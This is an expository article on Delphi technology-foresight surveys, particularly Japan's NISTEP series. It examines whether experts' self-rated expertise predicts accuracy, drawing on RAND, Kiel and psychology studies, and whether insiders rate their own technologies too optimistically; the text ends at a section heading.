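# Self-rated expertise and the reliability of agreement ratings in Delphi technology-foresight surveys

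## How a Delphi technology survey produces a ranking

A Delphi survey is an anonymous survey of experts in two or more rounds. After each round, the organisers show respondents a summary of everyone's answers and let them revise their own. Governments, companies and researchers use these surveys when they need a view of the future but have little data to extrapolate from. In a technology survey, a few dozen to several thousand experts judge a list of claims about future technologies, called statements, and the organisers rank the technologies by the answers. If respondents mark how far they agree with each statement, their marks are called agreement ratings. An agreement ranking orders the technologies by average rating or by the share of respondents who agree.

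No respondent knows every technology on a long list, but the questionnaire lets respondents answer outside their field. A battery chemist, for example, can also give opinions on river embankments. The organisers usually ask respondents to rate their own expertise in each technology, which is called a self-rating.

### From RAND to national surveys

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US military. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) complained that the most talkative member tends to sway a committee, whether or not they know the subject, that much of the talk is irrelevant, and that the group presses its members to compromise. To avoid these problems, RAND replaced discussion with questionnaires that respondents answered privately. The experimenters controlled what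 each respondent learned of the others' answers, and a statistic represented the group's opinion. A photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows the participants in separate cubicles. Dalkey considered a spread of opinions in the last round normal.

The Delphi method spread quickly. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, the standard early handbook, guessed that there had already been at least a thousand Delphi studies. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) reports that the Japanese government began its first survey in 1969, published it in 1971 and has repeated the exercise about every five years since. Japanese industry was then catching up with the West, and the government wanted a shared picture of where technology was heading. It sometimes acted on the results. In 1972, for example, ministries signalled to companies that they should back the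 fax machine. Most other countries let their forecasting lapse after the oil shock of the 1970s, which the forecasters had missed, but Japan continued. According to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, the first Japanese survey had 644 statements and 2,482 replies, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 statements.

Germany repeated that fifth survey a year later, and the two countries shared about 30 per cent of the statements in the sixth. According to CIGS (2024), a Japanese policy institute, Britain's first technology foresight programme and a French Delphi survey both date to 1994. The British programme combined a Delphi survey with other methods. Austria held a Delphi survey later in the decade.

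### One statement, step by step

In Japan's twelfth survey, held in 2024, the statement that ranked highest for importance was about raising the rate at which battery manufacturers reuse resources. The survey used the same steps to rank every statement. *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), a set of slides from the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which runs the survey, describes these steps.

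NISTEP appointed eight subcommittees to write the questionnaire, one for each broad field and each with about twelve experts, and together they settled on 836 statements. Such statements are hard to word well. One in the 1992 survey, which Yokoo reproduces, combined a widespread system for detecting cancer early, better public knowledge and an average five-year survival rate above 70 per cent. A respondent who believed in the screening but doubted the survival rate could still give only one answer. Smaller surveys can be more selective. *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2021) describes a survey on air travel in 2035 for which the researchers interviewed 18 experts, drafted 51 statements and kept 17, because a long questionnaire drives panellists away.

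For the previous survey, in 2019, NISTEP started with a core network of about 2,000 experts, asked some 80 learned societies and similar bodies to recruit participants, and publicized the survey through a national database with about 130,000 reachable researchers. In 2024, it addressed its invitation to people with specialist knowledge and asked them to tell others around them (NISTEP, 2024). This is a good way to reach many experts, but it does not produce a random sample, and nobody can calculate the response rate once people forward the invitation.

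The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024. Respondents chose freely which statements to answer, across fields if they wished, so each of the 836 statements had a panel of its own, made up of whoever had picked it. For every statement they chose, the self-rating came first:

- *High* covers, for example, people who now do research or other work related to the topic.
- *Medium* covers people who used to do such work, or who work in a neighbouring area.
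- *Low* covers people who have read specialist literature on the topic or heard experts talk about it.

The scale has no grade for knowing nothing, since even the lowest grade describes someone who has taken an interest. A respondent who picks the top grade for a technology is an insider, and everyone else who answers is an outsider. These labels apply separately to each technology, so the battery chemist is an insider on batteries and an outsider on embankments. RAND had tried several forms of self-rating by 1967.

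After the self-rating, respondents graded the topic's importance and Japan's international standing in it. They then gave one date for when the technology would become technically possible anywhere in the world and another for when it would be in use in Japan.

Before the second round, the organisers summarised the answers. For dates, the usual summary is the median and the two quartiles. Suppose nine respondents expect 2028, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2060. The median is the middle answer, 2035, and the quartiles, here 2031 and 2040, mark off the middle half of the panel. On the summary sheet that Yokoo reproduces, each round's set of dates appears as a flat pentagon whose left corner, peak and right corner mark the lower quartile, median and upper quartile. The respondent who answered 2060 could have answered 2100 without changing any of these three values. This protects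 the result from wild guesses but also hides the occasional outlier who is right. Yokoo gives the example of cloning livestock, which the panel expected in 2015 but scientists announced in February 1997, just after the panel had answered.

In the second round, the same people see these results and answer the same questions again. Some change their answers, usually towards the middle, though Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* reports that the median date moved for only about a fifth of the statements. Others drop out. NISTEP's 2019 survey had 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second, a loss of one in five. In RAND's original design, respondents whose answers lay far from the median also had to give their reasons, which the experimenters passed on for others to rebut. Large surveys tend to leave out this step.

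Koiwai (2026) reports the ranking in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, a news report on the results. The battery statement has an importance index of 1.95 on a scale from 0 to 2, followed by urban flood control (1.89), early warning of embankment failure (1.87), protection of control systems against intruders (1.85), and finer-grained weather and disaster forecasting (1.81). More than 4,700 experts took part in the survey as a whole. If the top grade counts 2 and every lower grade counts at least a point less, an index of 1.95 means that no more than one respondent in twenty chose a grade below the top. Japan's experts may really be that sure about batteries, or the people who picked the battery statement out of 836 may mostly have been people who care about batteries.

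NISTEP runs the survey to supply evidence for the government's science and technology plans. Cuhls reports that in the tenth survey, analysts kept the 312 of 932 statements that ranked in the top third for importance. They excluded the statement ranked 313th, however close its importance score was to that of the statement above it. They then combined importance with uncertainty and other scores to pick out groups of about 30.

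### What a grade of 4 means

Technology surveys rely on a few types of question. In an agreement question, respondents grade a dated claim, such as "a vaccine against HIV will be in routine use by 2040", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A respondent may agree because they expect the vaccine or because they want it. Schmalz and colleagues separated these reasons by having respondents rate each statement's probability, impact and desirability on seven-point scales. An importance question has no date, and its grades run from "very low" to "very high". NISTEP told respondents in 2024 that a topic could be important for people's happiness and a prosperous society, for solving global problems or for new knowledge, so two people could choose the same grade for different reasons. In the third common type, respondents give the year in which they expect the technology to be realised.

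A year is a quantity. The distance from 2030 to 2035 is the same as the distance from 2040 to 2045, and it makes sense to say that one panel expects a technology five years later than another. (NISTEP collects the years in five-year bands and also offers "will not be realised", which has no date at all. A median can cope with that answer as long as fewer than half the panel give it. An average cannot.)

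On a five-point agreement scale, a 4 means more agreement than a 3 and less than a 5, but not how much more or less. Nobody knows whether the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", or whether it is the same size for two respondents. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that it puts the grades in order without fixing the distances between them. To average the grades, the organisers have to assume those distances, and their choice can decide which statement ranks first. In an invented example, ten respondents rate two statements. All ten give statement A a 4, while six give statement B a 5 and four give it a 2.

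| Rule for ranking | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, grades scored 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | A |
| Average, grades scored 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 | B |
| Median grade | 4 | 5 | B |
| Share answering 4 or 5 | 100% | 60% | A |

All four rules respect the order of the grades, yet two rank A higher and two rank B higher. Often the choice of scores does not affect which statement ranks higher. If, for every grade, at least as many respondents placed A at that grade or higher as placed B there, then B cannot overtake A under any scoring that keeps the grades in order. The choice can change the ranking when the panel is divided over one statement, giving it both more high ratings and more low ratings than the other.

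The scoring scale is a convention, and it differs across reports of the Japanese surveys. In the tenth survey, Cuhls notes, "very high" counted 4, "high" 3, "low" 2 and "very low" 1, with no middle grade. Koiwai reports the twelfth on a scale from 0 to 2. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), who traced topics on artificial intelligence through the whole series in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, quote importance scores such as 84.

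### Two meanings of agreement, and two tests of a result

Writers on Delphi surveys use "agreement" to mean either that respondents agree with a statement or that they agree with one another. If every member of a panel strongly disagrees that fusion power will be cheap by 2035, their agreement ratings are as low as the scale allows, but their answers are identical. "Consensus" is better reserved for this similarity of answers, whatever the answer is. An average does not measure consensus, because a panel whose members all answer 3 has the same mean as a panel split evenly between 1 and 5. Official summaries can be unclear about this. NISTEP introduced its ninth survey's picture of life around 2025 as "the consensus of opinion from 2900 experts", but any set of answers has a median, even when the experts disagree widely.

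Reliability is also distinct from validity. A result is reliable to the extent that the same panel, or a similar one, would give it again. In 2019 a portable sensor for detecting infections scored 1.00 for importance. NISTEP put the topic to experts again in 2021, and Koiwai reports that it scored 1.44 and ranked sixth. The Covid-19 pandemic came between the two surveys and gave the experts good reason to think differently, so the jump is poor evidence that the panel was unreliable. A fair test of reliability needs a short gap, stable conditions and an unchanged question. Changes to the question are easy to overlook. The topic on intruders in control systems rose from 1.39 in 2021 to 1.85 in the twelfth survey, which Koiwai interprets as part of a growing emphasis on digital technology. But the 2019 questionnaire tied importance to the society that respondents wanted in thirty years, and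 the 2024 one did not. The highest score overall also rose, from 1.57 to 1.95. Part of the topic's rise may be due to the question or to the people who answered it.

Validity is how closely a result matches what it is meant to measure. A forecast can be checked against what later happens, and Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent of the statements in Japan's first five surveys had come true at least in part by the time of the ninth. Importance is harder to check, because no later event will show whether reusing battery materials mattered more than controlling floods. A panel could rank the same topic first in every survey, with perfect reliability, and be wrong each time. Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. Yokoo calls the share of forecasts that came true "reliability", while Dalkey used it for the range of the panel's estimates, which is a measure of consensus.

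Anyone using an agreement ranking therefore has to consider three questions. The first is who rated each statement, since the mix of experts and non-experts may vary between statements and the two groups may judge the same statement differently. NISTEP was already concerned about this in 2005, when its *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* included an appendix on how robust the results were to "expertise bias". The second is what a middling average means, since it can come from a panel that mostly gave middling ratings or from one split between high and low ratings. The third is how much the organisers can correct either problem by choosing the panel differently, weighting its answers or asking again.

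## What self-ratings of expertise measure

A survey that separates experts from non-experts relies on respondents' self-ratings because the organisers seldom have an alternative. Checking several thousand careers against 836 statements would take longer than the survey itself, and would be awkward after promising respondents anonymity. So it matters whether people who rate themselves highly know more, and whether knowing more makes their answers better. Experimenters have mostly tested both at once, by checking whether people with high self-ratings give more accurate answers.

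### Familiarity, rank and confidence

NISTEP's three grades measure familiarity, based on how close a respondent's work is to the topic. RAND tried three other kinds of self-rating, which Dalkey listed in 1967. Respondents ranked the questions by how competent they were to answer them, stated how confident they were in each answer, or compared their confidence with that of some reference group.

Respondents who rank questions by their own expertise cannot rate themselves highly on all of them, because they have to put some question last. For the same reason, rankings don't show whether one respondent knows more than another about every question. Grades allow that comparison, but only if respondents use them in the same way.

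Confidence is also different from competence. A battery chemist can know a great deal about solid-state cells and have little confidence in any date for their arrival in cars, because they know how many problems remain. Someone who has read one enthusiastic article may name a year without hesitation. The chemist will give the higher self-rating when asked how well they know the field, but the article's reader may give the higher one when asked how sure they are of their answer. John Ludlow, whose chapter in Linstone and Turoff describes Delphi surveys on pollution and planning in a region of Michigan, recommended separate scales for competence in a technical area, familiarity with a region and confidence in an estimate. RAND's experimenters collected competence ratings in some sessions and confidence ratings in others and reported the results together, which makes them harder to interpret.

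Vague labels also make self-ratings depend on whom respondents compare themselves with. Suppose two chemists both developed lithium cells for ten years and now manage people who do. The questionnaire offers "expert", "some knowledge" and "little knowledge". One chemist ticks "expert" because she compares herself with engineers in general, while the other ticks "some knowledge" because he compares himself with the dozen people who lead the field. The survey counts her as an insider and him as an outsider, although they know the same things.

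A concrete anchor removes most of this difference. If the top grade means "has published on this technology in the past five years, or works on it now", the two chemists only have to remember what they have done, and they should give the same answer. The organisers could, in principle, check it. NISTEP's wording is only partly concrete. It refers to actual work, but it offers its descriptions as examples, and "related to the topic" leaves each respondent to decide how closely the work must be related. Anchors also have drawbacks. An engineer in industry may know a technology thoroughly and never publish, and a researcher may publish on only a narrow part of it. An anchor also records only contact with a subject. Testing whether people with more contact give better answers requires questions with known answers.

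### RAND's almanac experiments

*The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments in which RAND used such questions in the spring and summer of 1968. The participants were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30 members. They gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions that could be checked in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The experimenters wanted questions that the students could not answer from memory but could reason about, with numerical answers so that they could measure each estimate's error.

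They measured a group's error by dividing its median answer by the true answer, taking the natural logarithm and ignoring the sign. An error of 0 means the median was correct, 0.69 means it was twice or half the true figure, and 1.1 means it was about three times or a third of it. Logarithms suit such data because individual answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

In several of the experiments, the students also rated their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5. The experimenters expected the students with the highest self-ratings to be more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group, but the results never confirmed this. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy (0 if the two are unrelated, 1 if they move together perfectly) ranged from .07 to .65, depending on the group. Self-ratings would be a useful guide to whom to believe in a group at the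 top of that range and almost worthless in one at the bottom, but the organisers of a real survey cannot tell which sort of group they have because they do not know the true answers.

Part of the difficulty was that accuracy depended a good deal on luck. The correlations between students' accuracy on the odd-numbered questions and their accuracy on the even-numbered ones were only about .4 to .6. Some students were better estimators than others, but twenty questions were too few to identify them well, and no self-rating can predict the part of a score that comes from chance.

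Group averages of the self-ratings were much more useful. When two groups answered the same 20 questions, the experimenters correlated the groups' average self-ratings across the questions. The correlations ranged from .60 to .95, with a mean of .81, so different groups of students tended to feel sure and unsure about the same questions. Groups also tended to make smaller errors on questions where their average self-rating was higher.

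Dalkey then sorted the questions by this average and by the standard deviation of the answers. The table gives the average first-round error in each class and, in brackets, the factor by which a group with that error misses the true answer.

| Group's average self-rating | Spread below 0.5 | Spread 0.5–0.99 | Spread 1.0–1.49 | Spread 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1.99 | – | 1.386 (4.0) | 1.114 (3.0) | 1.706 (5.5) |
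| 2–2.49 | – | 0.787 (2.2) | 0.843 (2.3) | 1.106 (3.0) |
| 2.5–2.99 | 0.655 (1.9) | 0.651 (1.9) | 0.767 (2.2) | 1.083 (3.0) |
| 3 or more | 0.139 (1.1) | 0.339 (1.4) | 0.966 (2.6) | 1.578 (4.8) |

In the column for spreads between 0.5 and 0.99, the answers are about equally scattered, but the error falls as the average self-rating rises. It drops from 1.386 (a factor of four) for a group that felt it knew nothing to 0.339 (40 per cent) for a group that felt fairly sure. The bottom row, for groups that felt sure, has the best result in the table where answers were similar and one of the worst where they were very different. In the two right-hand columns, the error falls at first and then rises in the bottom row. Dalkey attributed this to the small number of questions in those classes, which may be correct. The exception still matters for technology forecasting, where panels of confident specialists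 who contradict one another are common.

Dalkey thought the importance of this result "can hardly be overemphasized". The average self-rating and the spread had a correlation of only about .40, so an organiser might be able to use both to give each Delphi result a rough accuracy score before anyone knew the true answer.

### Sorting questions and sorting people

Self-ratings of expertise are poor individually but good on average because each one reflects a mix of how hard the question looks to everybody, how confident the respondent usually is, what they know about this particular question, and noise.

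Averaging a whole group's ratings of one question largely cancels out personal habits and noise, because some students are bold and others timid. The average mostly reflects the question's difficulty. When two students rate the same question, the difficulty is the same for both, so the difference between their ratings reflects a mixture of knowledge and temperament. The same set of ratings can therefore be a good guide to which questions are harder but a poor guide to which students know more.

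RAND's figures suggest that the single ratings were weak. Many of its groups had about 15 members. If averages over 15 people correlate at .81, the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of averages implies that two individual students' ratings would correlate at only about .22.

The encouraging half of RAND's result concerns average self-ratings, so it does not help separate insiders from outsiders, which requires sorting individuals. Even the average is harder to interpret in a technology survey. RAND's students answered every question in their session, but in surveys such as NISTEP's, respondents choose which statements to answer, so a high average self-rating may only mean that few non-specialists answered.

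### RAND's other results

Some of RAND's other work found more value in individual self-ratings. In the earliest of these studies, *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) asked 23 people twenty almanac questions and used the respondents' ratings of their own competence to compute the group's answer. In 1967, Dalkey reported that self-ratings had not correlated significantly with individual performance, but that RAND had usually managed to pick out a more confident subgroup that did slightly but consistently better than the whole group. In Robert Campbell's thorough doctoral thesis on business forecasting, the improvement appeared only when he combined two self-ratings, the ranking of the questions and the absolute grade of confidence. That makes some sense, because the ranking removes the effect of a respondent's general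 boldness, while the grade makes it possible to compare people again.

RAND returned to the problem in *The Delphi Method, III* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1969), which analysed whether self-ratings are a valid way to select more accurate subgroups. Later researchers concluded from it that groups with high self-ratings outperform groups with low ones. The subjects could look through all the questions before rating themselves on any, so each rating was partly a comparison between questions. In *Group Judgment Technology*, a research plan from the early 1970s, Dalkey and Shure summed up the evidence so far as a "small but statistically significant" correlation between self-rated competence on a question and accuracy. They also listed selection by self-rating among several changes that improved estimates much more than switching from face-to-face discussion to anonymous feedback had.

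These findings conflict less than they seem to. A small correlation is easy to miss in a group of 15 or 20 students, and it could well be .07 in one group and much higher in another. Selecting a subgroup also means averaging fewer answers, which can make the result less accurate. Dalkey's 1969 report shows the average error still falling as groups grew to 29 members, the largest size RAND used. If people's errors are independent, the random part of the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Keeping only the more confident half of a group then makes that part about 41 per cent larger. The people in that half would need individual errors about 29 per cent smaller than those of the whole group for their average to be as accurate. (The loss is smaller when everyone errs in the same direction, since averaging does not remove a shared error.) A subgroup can therefore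 consist of slightly better judges and still give a worse answer. Selection by self-rating helps only if the two halves differ enough in knowledge, and students guessing the number of telephones in Africa may not.

RAND also tested self-ratings on questions about future events. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) describes an experiment in May 1969 in which 151 students in eight groups made 40 predictions for the following weeks and months. The students rated themselves on each question before answering, and the experimenters could later check 32 of the predictions. The groups' medians for the number of aircraft hijackings to Cuba that summer were off by less than 20 per cent on average, but the groups missed the length of the first moonwalk by a factor of about five.

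The average self-rating tracked group error more closely here than on almanac questions. Higher ratings went with smaller errors, with a correlation of −.60 against −.46 for almanac questions, so the ratings accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in error instead of 21 per cent. Adding the spread of the answers raised these shares to 45 and 24 per cent. Together, the two measures are useful for flagging weak results, though even in the better case they left more than half of the variation unexplained. The correlations concern only group averages, so they do not show that a confident student predicted better than a hesitant one.

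### Bank staff forecasting their own business

Students may have had no expertise to rate. Brockhoff (1975), in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, studied professionals instead. In 1973, 32 employees of local banks came to the University of Kiel to answer questions about finance, banking, share prices and foreign trade. Half of the questions concerned facts about six months old, and the other half were forecasts, mostly for the next six months. Each person took part in a computer-based Delphi group of 5, 7, 9 or 11 members, and most of them later joined a face-to-face discussion. They rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5 as it came up, without having seen the rest.

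Brockhoff first checked whether the most accurate member on each question was also among those with the highest self-rating in the group. This was not the case for facts or forecasts, in either kind of group. The test is demanding, because luck will often make someone with a lower self-rating the most accurate, even when self-ratings contain some information. Brockhoff also tested whole groups. On questions of fact, a group's typical self-rating was not significantly related to its accuracy. On forecasts, a relation appeared in two of the four Delphi groups, those with five and nine members, but neither forecast especially well.

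Brockhoff concluded that the self-ratings depended substantially on how long people had worked in banking and much less on the particular question. In the discussions, the bankers also sometimes settled disputes by appealing to years in the job. Twenty years in a bank may be a fair basis for calling oneself an expert, but it does not mean that someone can answer a specific question, such as what a share will cost in November. Brockhoff suggested that it would be better to find out, for example, who regularly follows the relevant section of the banking statistics, which is a concrete criterion and narrower than a job title.

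The setting also affected the ratings. In the Delphi groups, between 13 and 18 per cent of self-ratings were a 4 or a 5, compared with between 7 and 11 per cent in the face-to-face groups, which drew on the same people. Members of the face-to-face groups sometimes asked one another directly for their ratings, and it is easier to call yourself an expert anonymously.

The Kiel experiment is weak evidence on its own, because it had only 32 participants and at most 20 questions per session. Short-term share prices are also a hard test, since professionals in general struggle to forecast them. Still, the experiment casts doubt on one explanation of the RAND results, that self-ratings would work if the raters were professionals.

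### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Psychologists have studied the same problem outside forecasting. In the best-known study, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. Those in the lowest quarter scored, on average, at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skill to answer well and to notice that they have answered badly, so the least skilled are the least able to recognise their poor performance. If this is right, self-ratings overstate expertise most among the people who know least.

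Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own ability. For example, students who had no idea of their own rank might all guess the 62nd percentile, since most people think they are a little better than average. The lowest-scoring quarter, whose average percentile must be about 12, would then appear to overrate themselves by 50 points. The highest-scoring quarter, whose average must be about 88, would appear to underrate themselves by 26.

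Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, avoided this sorting. They compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results, and checked whether low scorers misjudged themselves by more or whether the relation between estimates and scores was curved. They found neither. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, repeated the grammar and logic tests with far larger samples and concluded that weak performers are worse at judging whether an answer is correct. The dispute is therefore partly about which skill is tested.

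For a Delphi survey, the overall strength of the relation between self-ratings and performance matters more than whether low performers are especially bad at rating themselves. Even if the critics are right that they are no worse than other people, everyone could still be bad at it. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their performance. That is better than nothing but far too weak for identifying individual experts. The relation was stronger when people rated a specific ability than when they rated a broad one, which is a good reason to collect self-ratings for each statement, as NISTEP does, rather than once for a whole field.

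### From almanac questions to technology forecasts

Dalkey believed that the almanac results would carry over to predictions. He thought other experiments with economic and technological predictions had shown very little difference between the two kinds of question, but he wanted better-controlled studies to confirm this. The higher correlations for predictions in 1969 support him for group averages. Brockhoff found the opposite for individuals. He ranked the members of each of the four Kiel groups by accuracy on facts and again by accuracy on forecasts. The correlations between the two rankings were −.30, −.39, .36 and −.15, so how well members knew the recent past of German banking did not indicate how well they would predict its near future. Rowe and Wright were still pointing to shortcomings in the research on whether methods such as Delphi are valid in *The impact of task characteristics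 on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996).

Experiments in which students answer almanac questions lack most of what makes a technology survey difficult. None of the students were insiders on questions such as the number of women marines in 1945, so those who rated themselves 2 and those who rated themselves 4 were probably just making different sorts of guess. In a technology survey, the same difference in rating may separate a person who builds the device from one who has read about it. Experiments on people who all know about equally little therefore tend to understate how useful self-ratings can be when knowledge really differs. Dalkey thought that the members' knowledge of the subject was probably the most important factor, and the one his experiments could control least.

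The time horizon also differs, since RAND's longest predictions reached only about six months ahead. A statement about 2050 depends on future discoveries, prices, laws and wars, so detailed knowledge of today's batteries covers only part of it. Dalkey and Shure divided expertise into background information and skill at estimating. A familiarity scale measures only background information, and skill at estimating may matter more over 25 years.

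An almanac question also has one correct number, so the experimenters could calculate the error in each answer. Nobody can repeat the RAND test on ratings of agreement and importance, even in hindsight, because they have no correct value.

Finally, the students had no stake in the answers to the almanac questions. A battery chemist who rates their expertise as high has usually spent a career on batteries, applied for grants to work on them and hoped that the technology would succeed. The experiment could not test how such a stake affects a forecast.

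## How people rate the technologies they work on

Technology survey panels include both insiders and outsiders, which allows a comparison that RAND's experiments did not. The insider gap is the difference between the two groups' average answers to the same statement. If insiders on average expect solid-state batteries in ordinary cars by 2032 and outsiders expect them by 2038, the gap is six years. The gap is a bias only if the insiders' average is less accurate than the outsiders'.

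### The German and Austrian surveys

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) looked for such a gap in the 1993 German and 1998 Austrian surveys.

The Austrian survey had the unusual aim of finding niches in which Austria could lead within fifteen years (Tichy 2000, *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft*). Its organisers asked 350 experts where the country was competitive, settled on seven fields, such as organic food, medical technology and new materials, and had a working group in each field pick about 40 promising innovations. They then sent the lists to 3,750 other experts. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Delphi Austria*, 1,127 experts took part in the two rounds. Respondents graded each innovation for novelty, importance, feasibility and desirability, and judged Austria's chances of leading in research, in organisational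 and social implementation, and in commercial use. They also graded their own knowledge of each question.

Tichy found that the more highly respondents rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those with the top self-rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in academia or public administration. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was and whether the country could lead in exploiting it commercially. Top self-raters' optimism was also stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. Tichy still considered self-rating an appropriate way to select experts. This is compatible with the poor results at RAND and Kiel if the aim is to find people who know a field, which is easier than finding those who will forecast it best.

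Tichy's earlier analysis of the Austrian answers compared whole occupational groups and found that scientists were generally the most positive. They gave above-average grades for novelty, importance and Austria's chances in research. Business people were the most positive about commercial use, and the remaining respondents, mostly administrators, were the most positive about desirability. Tichy took this as a sign that each group was rather uncritical of its own activity. The scientists' lead is compatible with the later finding that insiders in business are more optimistic than insiders at universities. Scientists also rated their own knowledge above average, so their group probably contained more insiders, which could have raised its average.

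Even the outsiders in this survey viewed the innovations favourably. The working groups had picked the innovations for their promise, and 92 per cent of respondents considered them desirable. The average grade for novelty was 2.2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, although Tichy did not think the list especially innovative. The Austrian gap is therefore between favourable and even more favourable answers, and it might be larger in a panel with more sceptical outsiders.

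### What insiders know and what they overlook

Insiders may be more optimistic simply because they know more, and knowledge can make a large difference to predictions. Werner and Zeidler (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate. Households that made more effort or reasoned in a more structured way did better, but were still much less accurate than the economists.

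If insiders rate their technologies differently from outsiders because they know more, their ratings should be closer to the eventual outcome, and outsiders should move towards them after reading their reasons. Insiders should also be more optimistic than outsiders about some technologies and more pessimistic about others, because inside information is sometimes bad news. A battery chemist may have heard of a promising new electrolyte, or of a fault that ruins it after 200 charges. Knowledge alone is a less convincing explanation when insiders are more optimistic across a whole survey, unless outsiders are generally too pessimistic about technology.

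Tichy attributed the optimism partly to involvement. People who work on a technology often think about how it could succeed, and they consider it important. If this causes the optimism, it should rise with closeness to the work, even among people with no money at stake. Tichy found this rise, but self-ratings usually reflect both knowledge and involvement, so either could explain it. People who have left a field would make a good test, since they keep much of their knowledge but have less reason to defend the technology. NISTEP's middle grade is too broad to identify them because it also covers people from neighbouring areas.

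Tichy also thought that insiders underestimate how hard it is to realise a technology and bring it into ordinary use. A chemist may know how to make a cell last longer, but putting it into most cars also requires factories, safety rules, charging points and buyers. If insiders neglect these obstacles, the gap should be small for statements about a first prototype and large for statements about widespread use. It should also be large for mature technologies, where most of the remaining work lies outside the laboratory, and for organisational innovations, which depend on the cooperation of many people. Tichy's results for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones fit this well. The Austrian Academy of Sciences reports that the panel as a whole somewhat doubted that organisational innovations were feasible, and insiders seem to have doubted it less.

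Neglect of diffusion less easily explains why people in business were more optimistic than academics, since they deal with customers and regulators more and should be more aware of the obstacles. NISTEP's paired dates for technical possibility and actual use allow a cleaner test. If insiders neglect diffusion, they should leave less time between the two dates than outsiders do.

### Wishes and interests

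People may also expect a technology because they want it, which psychologists call desirability bias. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones and undesirable developments as less probable. The effect shrank over the rounds but did not necessarily disappear. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists it among the biases in panellists' initial estimates.

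This pattern could arise even if people's wishes do not affect their estimates. Someone who thinks a cheap battery would be very useful has a good reason to expect companies to invest in it, and people may come to like what they consider inevitable. The same difficulty arises in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which asked AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Those who wanted AGI as fast as possible and those who never wanted it held different technical beliefs, but either the preference or the belief could have come first.

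Desirability bias can produce a gap between insiders and outsiders only if insiders want the technology more. In the Austrian survey, nearly everyone wanted the innovations, and the group that rated them most desirable consisted mainly of administrators. Desirability, at least as the survey measured it, therefore does not explain why insiders in business were the most optimistic. The ratings may have missed differences in how strongly people wanted an innovation, since an official may approve of a new alloy while a manufacturer needs it to survive.

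Organisers can check for desirability bias only if they ask about probability and desirability separately. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi survey on European AI policy, did this for eight statements, including one that the EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies. Only 21 or 22 experts answered each question, too few for a useful comparison of insiders and outsiders.

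Respondents may also answer strategically, giving more favourable answers than they believe because the results could affect their funding. They usually know that governments use these surveys to set research priorities. Anonymity does not remove the incentive, since a high ranking helps everyone in the field and nobody can trace the exaggeration. If strategic answers cause the gap, it should be largest on questions that influence budgets, such as importance and national leadership, and among people whose employers would benefit. The optimism of business insiders about commercial leadership fits this prediction. The same people should also give less favourable answers when the results will not affect funding.

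Experts who answer strategically may be optimistic on some questions but not others. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of 22 specialists in biostasis, the preservation of people or other organisms for possible later revival. It notes that some of the researchers' careers may depend on continued funding, which presumably makes them less likely to say that no more research is needed. A researcher in this position benefits most from describing the problem as important and solvable, but not yet solved.

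Studies of large projects suggest that both honest mistakes and people's interests can distort forecasts. *Optimism and calibration in risk assessment* attributes bias in forecasts of the engineering resources needed for complex aerospace systems to both cognitive limits and incentives. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes tests of technical, psychological and political-economic explanations for inaccurate forecasts in transport projects. Poor data should lead to errors in both directions, while sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration both make a project look better than it is. These last two are very hard to tell apart in a Delphi survey, which collects only the answers.

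### Who joins a field and who answers

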